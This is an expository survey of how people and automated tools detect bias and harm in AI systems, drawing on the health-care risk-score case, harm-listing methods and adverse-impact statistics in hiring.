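# Human and automated detection of bias and harm in deployed AI systems

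## What counts as bias or harm, and how detection is measured

Detecting bias and harm in AI means finding out whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others or portrays them in harmful ways. These systems sort job applications, answer customers, recommend products and check claims for public benefits. Both people and software do the detecting, and the software now includes AI models that test and judge other AI models.

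American hospitals and insurers use risk-prediction tools to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used commercial tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

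The tool did not use race as an input. Its maker had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The problem was that the tool used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate forecast of cost ranked them as healthier than they were. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisited the case in 2024, treats it as an example of label bias, where the outcome that a model learns to predict differs from the outcome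 that people care about.

In the study's simulation, removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which only loosely describes what the study did. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target and 26.7% with chronic conditions, still short of 46.5%. The algorithm's maker later confirmed the bias on its own data for 3.7 million patients, and a target that combined health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

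This case involves finding a disparity, foreseeing who would be hurt and understanding the social setting. Finding the disparity was mostly arithmetic, once somebody had scores, race and health records in one place and had decided to compare scores with health. Comparing scores with costs would have made the tool look unbiased. Foreseeing who would be hurt needed no data from the tool. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs, and anyone who knew this could have predicted the effect of using cost as the target. Understanding the social setting shows why the gap matters. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poor transport, the demands of jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. These explanations suggest that lower spending reflects care that patients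 needed and did not get, whereas the gap might be harmless if one group simply got the same care for less money.

### Disparity, harm and audit

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes, errors or treatment. Measuring one does not establish whether it is unjust. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two uses of location. An insurer that charges more for flood cover in a rainy district than in a desert is responding to physical risk. A lender that marks down applicants because they live in a poor neighbourhood is using the address as a proxy for economic disadvantage. Both practices would produce regional gaps. Jafta and colleagues therefore want a regulator to declare, before anyone looks at the outcomes, which people count as comparable and how much regional variation is legitimate, because someone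 who decided afterwards could adjust these criteria to reach any verdict. Even a positive finding under their protocol is evidence of a disparity and does not prove that discrimination caused it.

The word "bias" combines a measurable claim with a moral one. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) defines it as systematic and unfair deviation, in data or in results, that disadvantages particular people or groups. A statistician can show that a deviation is systematic, but whether it is unfair depends on a standard that people have to supply. Similarly, *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of software methods, defines a "fairness bug" as any mismatch between a system and the fairness conditions that its developers adopted. The health-care tool would have had no bug under this definition if the condition had been equal accuracy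 in predicting cost.

Harms also differ in kind. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits Barocas and colleagues (2017) with the distinction most of the field now uses, between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm is being denied a job, loan, benefit or service. Representational harm is being stereotyped, demeaned or left out, as when an image search for "doctor" returns more men than women. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, adds quality-of-service harm, where a product such as speech recognition works worse for some people than for others. One fault can cause several kinds of harm. Shelby and colleagues cite an online advertising system that showed ads containing the word "arrest" more often on searches for names associated with Black people. This is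 demeaning, and it might also lead an employer who ran the search to reject an applicant. These two kinds of harm call for different detection work, because analysts can count refused loans from records, but someone has to read a sentence to judge whether it is demeaning.

The affected group consists of the people a system decides about or portrays, whether or not they use it. The patients in the 2019 study never operated the tool, and a patient who does not know a score exists cannot complain about it.

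An audit is a planned examination of an AI system for bias or harm, by its maker, its user or an outsider. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use a stricter definition, counting only assessments that are done by people separate from the team that built the system, directed at a specific target and meant to hold somebody to account. Papers also differ on what an "external" auditor is. Birhane and colleagues use the term for an auditor with no contract with the organisation under examination, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses it for an independent party that the organisation hires, and uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the organisation does not hire. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the toolmaker until they had finished, so they are external under the first definition and third-party under the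 second. They also had data that outsiders seldom get on the tool's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health.

### Who and what does the detecting

Affected people notice harm from their own experience, and ordinary users come across faults while using a product. Organisations also pay raters to label outputs according to written instructions, and call in experts in fields such as law, medicine or linguistics. A case reviewer sees an AI recommendation on a single case and makes the decision. Doctors did this in the 2019 study and corrected very little of the bias. They were given information from the records of patients above the 55th percentile of risk and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each band of risk scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness in each band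 would have given 26.9%.

Statistical tests are the oldest of the tools. They compare recorded outcomes between groups. One such measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a scoring rule. Classifiers sort text or images into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful". A model judge is a language model used to judge whether another system's output is biased or harmful. An auditing agent is an AI system that devises and runs tests on another system, and often scores the results.

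People and tools are harder to separate than these lists suggest, because people choose what most tools measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of measuring how much of a chatbot's text demeans social groups. Somebody first has to pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then have to define "demeaning" and tie the definition to things that can be counted, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. Wallach and colleagues suggest that sociolinguists, who know the patterns, could do the counting, or members of the groups, who know the experience, or crowdworkers, who are cheaper but may need more training. A model judge can do the counting instead, but it still depends on the groups and definitions that people chose.

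*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that neutralises the clues to an applicant's group, scores the application again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. The check needs only two queries per applicant, but it detects only the influence of clues that the software's operators thought to list. Law, Du and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 modellers at one technology company for *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*. Ten wanted automated detection of group biases, three of them partly because biases are hard to foresee. Five had trouble getting data on who belonged to which group, which any test of group differences requires. One added that whether a pattern is a bias is "a function of the domain", and that a person would have to be involved in deciding.

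### Scoring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a human or automated detector works. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of real faults that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of faultless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real faults.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are biased, and a detector flags 40 of the biased answers and 95 of the other 950. Its sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. But only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, so its precision is about 30%. If 500 of the 1,000 answers had been biased, the same detector would have flagged 400 of them and 50 of the rest, and its precision would have been 89%. Precision depends on how common the fault is, so it can fall when a detector moves from a test set full of bad examples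 to a live system where they are rare.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) shows this effect in real data. It scored a model judge against human labels for hate speech. On the original texts, the judge had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a precision of 81.7%. On 900 newly generated texts, sensitivity was almost the same (91.9%), but precision fell to 78.5% because a smaller share of the texts were hateful. The accuracy figures imply that this share fell from nearly half to about a quarter, while the judge's false alarm rate roughly halved, from about 18% to about 9%.

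Detectors also differ in whether they more often miss harm or flag it wrongly. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on human rights violations and found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about fourteen to one under one set of instructions and twenty to one under another. Adding worked examples reduced the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses throughout. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typos and informal spelling make model judges more likely to call a passage biased.

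Whether a false alarm or a missed case is worse depends on how a flag is used. False alarms are acceptable in a first screen for human reviewers, as long as there are not so many that the reviewers stop reading, but they are not acceptable in a public accusation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for factors that sway a language model's decisions but go unmentioned in its written reasoning. It accepts missed biases in exchange for fewer false ones, on the ground that the credibility of the reported biases matters more than completeness. A low count from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a system is free of bias.

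### When nobody knows the right answer

All three measures require a list of which cases are really faulty, and for bias that list often does not exist. Wallach and colleagues point out that concepts like demeaning speech have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. Researchers mostly use human judgments instead, although human raters agree only moderately about social bias in *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of bias in conversations. If a comparison between people and machines treats the human labels as the truth, a tool can at best match the labellers, and any problem it detects that they missed counts as an error.

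Even where everyone would agree on a fault once they saw it, a detector can only be scored on faults that somebody has found. Suppose reviewers know of 40 faults in a system and a tool catches 30 of them. Its sensitivity is 75% on the known faults but unknown on the rest, which may outnumber them. Before 2019, a test set that used calibration on cost as its standard would have listed the health-care algorithm as faultless and counted any detector's flag on it as a false positive.

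Jafta and colleagues argue that nobody can learn an audit's error rates from real decisions, because the true fairness of a real system is unknown. Researchers therefore build systems whose faults they control. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 residents, made the decisions fair in some and unfair in others, and counted how often a statistical audit was right. An audit that made no allowance for legitimate regional clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems, and one with a threshold carried over from another population flagged up to 21.0%. Calibrating the audit separately on each city reduced false alarms to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but in a deliberately hard setting it then caught only 22.4% of the unfair systems. A clean result from that audit would be weak evidence that a system is fair.

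The same approach works for newer detectors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups' average predictions, then measured how closely automated auditors could estimate each gap. More queries and more computing power helped these auditors more than access to the classifier's inner workings did. For auditing agents, *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses models with planted biases in medical questions. The agent starts from ten observations: three that show the bias, two with the patient's demographic detail swapped and five ordinary ones. It investigates within a budget, gives a verdict of "biased", "clean" or "inconclusive", and describes the bias in its own words. Another model then grades that description against the true one.

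Tests with planted faults measure detection accurately, but only for faults that somebody thought to plant. Goyal and colleagues could compute an exact error because they had defined unfairness in advance as a gap in average predictions, which is one standard among several. A researcher could have planted the health-care algorithm's fault in such a test only if they already suspected that cost was a poor measure of need.

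## Listing who could be harmed, and how

Before they test anything, auditors have to list the groups that a system could hurt, the ways it could hurt each of them, and how likely and severe each harm would be. They choose their data and tests based on this list, so a harm that nobody wrote down will probably go unmeasured.

Companies usually do this work as part of an impact assessment, a structured review of what a system could do to people, for which teams often fill in a form. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper about developers who see "responsible AI" as somebody else's job, mentions several such forms, including a Microsoft template for reviews before a product's release. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, each team filled in one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version conducted first interviews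 with job candidates. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms, but noted that they had received little testing.

A form still leaves open whom to consider. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) address this with a grid that has stakeholders as rows and ways the system can go wrong as columns. For hiring, the stakeholders include the applicant, other and future applicants, the hiring manager, the employer, the system's developers, the applicant's family and friends, and applicants from particular demographic groups. The errors include rejecting a good candidate or passing a poor one, once or repeatedly. Each cell becomes a short, unfinished scenario: you are an applicant, the system has wrongly found you unqualified, and you may suffer because... A person or a language model then finishes the sentence. In the content moderation scenario, the answers included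 more representational harms when the system missed toxic posts and more allocative harms when it flagged harmless ones.

### A list for a résumé screener

Suppose an employer buys software that scores résumés, writes a two-line summary of each applicant and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. Part of the list might look like this:

| Group | Possible harm | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants of one sex or ethnic group | They miss interviews that equally qualified people get | Impact ratio; share of qualified applicants rejected in each group, where reviewers who have not seen the scores decide who is qualified |
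| Applicants who stopped work through illness or to raise children | The software treats the gap as a weakness | Change in score when an auditor removes the gap from an otherwise identical résumé |
| Applicants with unusual résumé formats or foreign qualifications | The software misreads their experience | Share of jobs and degrees that it extracts correctly, by group |
| Applicants whom the summaries describe | Summaries use stereotypes, such as "supportive" for women and "ambitious" for men | Share of summaries that raters find stereotyped, by group |
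| People applying to several employers that use the same product | One error shuts them out everywhere | Share of applicants whom every employer rejects, by group |
| Future applicants | Members of a group hear that they have no chance and stop applying | Change in the group's share of applications |
| Applicants' families | Lost income and strain | None in the employer's records; interviews |

Somebody on the audit team has to know that women take more time out of work to raise children than men do in order to write the entry on career gaps. The team then asks how the software could turn that difference into a harm. If its maker trained it to imitate past hiring decisions, and recruiters used to mark applicants down for gaps, the software has probably learned to do the same. Comparing its scores with those decisions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two would match well, much as the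 health-care tool's scores matched patients' costs. An auditor who suspects that the software penalizes gaps can instead submit the same résumé with and without one and compare the scores.

Some entries are harder to turn into tests. An employer may have no data on which applicants are disabled, and its files never show a family's lost income. These entries should still stay on the list, because otherwise the audit will cover only the harms that are easy to count.

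Likelihood and severity also need to be estimated for each group. If 10,000 people apply and 50 of them use a format that the software cannot read, the chance of losing an applicant this way is 0.5% overall but 100% for those 50. If most of the 50 trained in the same country, marking the harm "unlikely" hides a near-total exclusion. Severity also varies by group, since a missed interview does more harm to somebody who has been out of work for a year than to somebody looking for a better job.

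### Experts, laypeople and affected people

Experts write most of these lists. They know how systems fail and what the law requires, but their judgement is limited to their professional experience, argues *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), and some harms become visible only to users and affected groups. The paper also reports that some scholars worry companies assessing themselves will pick the risks that are easiest to address.

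Laypeople list some different harms than experts do. For *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 people in the United States to invent uses for a present-day and a future AI system, choose one, and describe how it could hurt people through misuse and through failure. They also named the groups that would suffer most and rated the harm on an eight-point scale. Participants raised distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which an expert taxonomy had covered in less detail or not at all. They seldom mentioned two harms that experts discuss, environmental damage and the working conditions of people who label data.

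How often people mention a harm is a poor measure of how severe they think it is. In the failure scenarios, economic harm was the most common theme, appearing in 33.6% of answers with an average severity of 4.6, while physical harm appeared in 29.8% and averaged 6.3. Mun and colleagues sorted the answers into ten themes, none of which is discrimination. People may not think of discrimination when they answer an open question about AI in general, so an auditor who wants laypeople's views on unequal treatment should probably ask about it directly, and about a specific system.

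People in an affected group can want different things from those close to them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autism, where carers and relatives may press for medical treatment while autistic people often prefer accommodations and less stigma. A list of harms based only on carers' views would leave out what autistic people care about most.

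Many workshops ask participants to imagine the affected group instead of inviting its members. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested two established methods. In a Futures Wheel, a team writes the AI system's widespread use in the middle of a board, adds the consequences everyone finds plausible, and then adds the consequences of those, out to a third ring. This suits slow, indirect harms, such as a group no longer applying for jobs. In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a stakeholder and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Teams had to do this for one stakeholder they could relate to and one they could not. Both methods clearly outperformed a blank board. But the participants all had university degrees and played the part of the company's developers, so their maps recorded outsiders'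 guesses about what other people would feel.

### Lists written by language models

The simplest automated method is to give a language model a description of the system and ask it to list possible harms. *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people building AI applications, starts from the builder's instructions to the model and generates possible uses, then stakeholders for each use, then harms for each stakeholder, as a branching diagram. The builder can edit or add to any branch. Asking for uses first helps because a tool for summarising documents could harm different people in a law firm than in a benefits office. The diagram stops at the harms, so an auditor still has to find a measurable sign of each one.

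Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave models examples to learn from. They collected articles about AI that 266 news outlets in 30 countries had published between 2020 and mid-2023, and used GPT-3.5 to extract 37,689 pairs, each with a description of a technology and one negative impact. They trained GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, on most of these pairs to write an impact when given a description. They compared these models with GPT-4 and an instruction-following version of Mistral, which were only asked for one negative impact. Each of the four models wrote one sentence for each of 514 held-back descriptions.

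The researchers first checked whether each sentence described a negative impact. All the sentences from GPT-4 and the instruction-following Mistral did, compared with 85% from the trained GPT-3 and 91% from the trained Mistral. They then scored the coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility of the sentences that passed. GPT-4 did best on plausibility, with 99% of its impacts rated "very plausible", but most of its sentences could have included more explanation.

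The impacts fall into ten categories drawn from the news articles. The trained models' output covered all ten. GPT-4's output included nothing about AI-generated content, such as fake images that hinder the police, or about the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. The output of the instruction-following Mistral included nothing about AI-generated content or about AI governance, which includes decisions that nobody can explain. Economic impacts made up 25% of GPT-4's output and 10% of the news sample.

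These gaps are weaker evidence than they may seem. The two categories that GPT-4 missed made up only about 3% of the news sample, and each model had one try per description, so asking for ten harms might have filled the gaps. The trained models also learned from the same news that supplied the categories, so one would expect them to match it. The categories were not designed for bias either, and the misidentification of transgender people and people of colour fell under "societal impacts", along with disinformation and deepfakes. The models are now old, but a model's first answers still tend to cluster around a few familiar harms.

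News is also a skewed source. Allaham and colleagues later extracted 47,731 negative impacts from English-language articles in 27 countries and found that the mix of risks varied by country and by the outlet's political leaning. Loss of agency, which appears in research on AI harms, was missing from the earlier news sample. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them also can't tell a journalist about it.

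The system in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a new product with 2,034 reports of past AI incidents and controversies, using features such as technology, industry and type of user, and returns the five most relevant reports. A language model then writes a scenario for how something similar could happen with the new product, and the system suggests ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change. The original eight features described a product's users but not other people it might affect. That is a large gap for a résumé screener, which recruiters use but which can harm applicants. After 21 people familiar with AI tried the system, the researchers used their comments to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and applicable laws.

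### How the lists compare

Buçinca and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and a model working separately. They gave 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3 the same unfinished scenarios about hiring, lending, content moderation, workplace messages and medical diagnosis, with three completions from each side, and collected 4,113 answers. Only 7% of the answers were nonsense or described no harm, and people had written nearly two thirds of those, even after the researchers had replaced about 40% of the crowd's responses.

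In the hiring scenario, the crowd named an average of 11.1 different kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 named 10.9, and together they named 13.6, so about 8.4 kinds came from both, 2.7 from the crowd alone and 2.5 from GPT-3 alone. For software that monitors workplace messages, about as many kinds came from both (8.6), but each side alone added more than five, so the shared kinds made up about 45% of the combined list, compared with 62% in hiring. Across all the scenarios, the crowd wrote more about representational, legal and reputational harms, and GPT-3 wrote more about allocative harms, well-being and poor quality of service, though this difference was weak in hiring. The combined list drew on twice as many answers, so either side could probably have closed part of the gap by writing more.

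Govers and colleagues studied a newer model as an assistant to teams. In ten workshops in mid-2025, 54 people listed benefits, risks and remedies for a chatbot companion or for a system that helps to allocate donor kidneys. Half of the teams could call on a tool based on GPT-4.1, which offered hints, refined ideas, grouped them and looked up real incidents. People working in law or AI engineering then rated every item. The results for risks were as follows:

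| Risks | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Likelihood (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

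The paper's main figure for the chatbot is a 48% increase in items with AI, but most of the extra items were benefits and remedies. Risks alone rose 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. The chatbot's risks scored significantly higher on plausibility, likelihood and severity, while the kidney system's risks improved only in how specific they were to the system. There were six workshops on the chatbot and four on the kidney system, so one talkative team could have shifted the counts.

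Fewer than a quarter of the ideas in the assisted lists came directly from the tool. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people listed were more systemic and longer-term, while the tool's mostly concerned what the model could or could not do, but they gave no count for this. If this holds generally, a model asked about a résumé screener will readily suggest that the screener might misread a résumé, while people will be more likely to suggest that a whole group might stop applying.

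A longer list also takes more reading. The nine professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed found harms they thought they would have missed, but some pointed out that the tool replaces imagining harms with reviewing them. They disagreed on whether to consult it at the start or only as a later check. Most participants in the 2025 workshops wanted to produce their own ideas first, and one said that under time pressure team members became "less critical of what the tool said". It seems safer for people to list harms themselves first, because this preserves ideas they might not have had after seeing the model's list.

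### Can a model stand in for affected people?

Inviting affected people takes time and money, so a team might instead tell a model to answer as a blind applicant or a Black woman. Wang and colleagues tested this substitution with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. For each identity, they collected answers from people who had it, people who did not have it but answered as if they did, and models told to adopt it. They then used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of the two human groups and see which group's they resembled more.

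When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers think this happens because text on the web is seldom labelled with its author's identity, and when a passage does name a group, an outsider may well have written it.

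The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When describing being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, while the human answers included somebody who uses both "he" and "they". Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which pushes out rarer experiences. This lack of variety may be the more damaging fault for an audit, because the harms a team fails to foresee are often those that only part of a group experiences.

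Two remedies helped somewhat. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Making the output more random increased its variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before it matched the variety of human answers on most measures.

Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that models reproduce the results of human surveys and experiments. Wang and colleagues reply that they chose questions on which groups differ, compared individual answers instead of averages, and let people write freely instead of ticking boxes. They found no such misportrayal in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic. They accept simulated participants for pilot studies, or where the questions would distress real people. Their experiments date from mid-2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.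 They expect the faults to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting web text, but make no claim about models trained in other ways.

In one test, they asked four models what harms might come from an app that lets people rent each other's personalities, along with two other open questions. On three of the models, personas built from random details, such as owning a cat named George, gave a wider range of answers than demographic personas. A team that only wants a longer list of harms therefore doesn't need a model to impersonate a minority. If the team wants to know what blind applicants fear from a résumé screener, it should ask them. Empathy Mapping has the same weakness as impersonation when no member of the group takes part.

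### Listed harms and later events

Judging a harm plausible does little to show whether it will happen. Allaham and Diakopoulos scored more than 1,900 negative impacts and found none implausible. Tang and colleagues tested their system on products that appeared after its training data ended, and a model judge rated its choice of incidents above a generic baseline's in 85% of comparisons. This shows that the incidents still looked relevant, but nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harm.

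The closest check against real events uses companies' statements to investors. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents in which these companies' AI systems had caused harm, and looked for the same type of harm, out of 24 types, in the companies' filings before and after. The company had already disclosed that type of risk in 45% of cases, and in 50% it had disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next filing. For discrimination, that second share was between 55% and 64%. Of 82 discrimination incidents at companies that had not disclosed the risk, one led to its disclosure afterwards.

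Coverage has improved a great deal. For representational harms, the share that never appeared fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. Companies may now foresee such harms, or they may just be listing more. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a company that named all 24 types every year would never miss one. The study measures something like sensitivity but nothing like precision, because it does not count the disclosed risks that never led to an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where companies' risk disclosures used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to list the risk regardless of their exposure.

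Company filings are a poor substitute for an impact assessment. A company may foresee a harm and leave it out because it would cost investors little, so an omission does not prove that the company failed to foresee the harm. Still, companies had disclosed the type of harm beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the AI system, compared with 24% where they had only used it. An employer that buys a résumé screener is in the second group, and it cannot assume that the supplier has considered its particular applicants.

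## Measuring gaps in recorded decisions

An employer that buys a résumé screener can test for some of the harms on its list without an experiment, because its records show who applied for which job and whom the software passed. The only other information the analysis needs is each applicant's group, which is usually harder to obtain because many applicants don't state their race or sex and some employers don't let the software's maker ask.

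### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for a finance job, and the software selects 600 White applicants and 450 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, American regulators treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a gap in selection that may justify an investigation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A selection method with an adverse impact may still be lawful if it is related to the job and the business needs it.

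The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If 20 people from each group had applied and the software had selected 12 and 9, the ratio would still be 0.75, but luck could easily explain a difference of three people. The two-sample z-test deals with this by dividing the gap between the two rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the finance job, p is 0.525 and the denominator is 0.0223, so z is 0.15 divided by 0.0223, or about 6.7. Analysts usually use 1.96 as the threshold, because if the software had no tendency to favour either group, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. At the same selection rates with 20 applicants per group, z would be 0.95.

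In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 100,000 people from each group apply and the software selects 60% of one group and 59% of the other, z is about 4.6, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. For this reason, auditors often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 before they report adverse impact.

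The four-fifths rule may soon lose federal backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has proposed rescinding its interpretive guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact.

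### Which decisions to count together

Suppose the same company also uses the software for a warehouse job, and another 1,000 people from each group apply. An analyst can test each job separately or add them together:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83 (White) | 4.5 |
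| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.75 (Black) | 6.7 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 0.95 (Black) | 1.6 |

The combined figures pass both tests because the higher rate for Black applicants in the warehouse nearly cancels out the lower rate in finance. Black applicants for finance jobs still face that lower rate. The warehouse gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the ratio of the two rates stays above the four-fifths threshold.

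Combining data from two jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither. Suppose the software selects 20% of both Black and White applicants for finance jobs and 60% of both for warehouse jobs. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for finance, 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the warehouse, and the rest of each group applies for the other job, the overall selection rates are 28% and 52%, a ratio of 0.54. The software treats both groups alike within each job, and the gap arises because they apply for different jobs. The company might still want to examine its recruitment to learn why so few Black people apply to the warehouse.

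Testing each job separately avoids both mistakes, but it leaves fewer applicants in each test and requires more tests. If an employer tests 1,000 jobs in which the software has no tendency to favour anyone, about 50 will pass 1.96 by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is a common remedy. Analysts convert each z into a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and rank the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 tests and a 5% limit, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, the hundredth with 0.005, and so on. They find the last p-value that falls below its limit and keep that result and everything ranked ahead of it. On average, no more than about 5% of the results they keep should be flukes. The correction raises precision but lowers sensitivity, since some real gaps will miss the stricter limits.

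### The pymetrics study

The choice between combined and separate tests made a large difference in a study of real hiring software. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four years of records, ending in December 2022, from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The records covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

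Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to use game results to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in pymetrics's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants were recommended. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

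The company aimed to remove bias from every model it produced. Outside researchers whom it funded inspected seven models and found that it had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. In an analysis published in 2023, its own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all the applications. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. With this many applications, z would be around 40, so chance does not explain the gap, but the gap is too small to violate the four-fifths rule.

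They then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines do for a single employer, and left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race:

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
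| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

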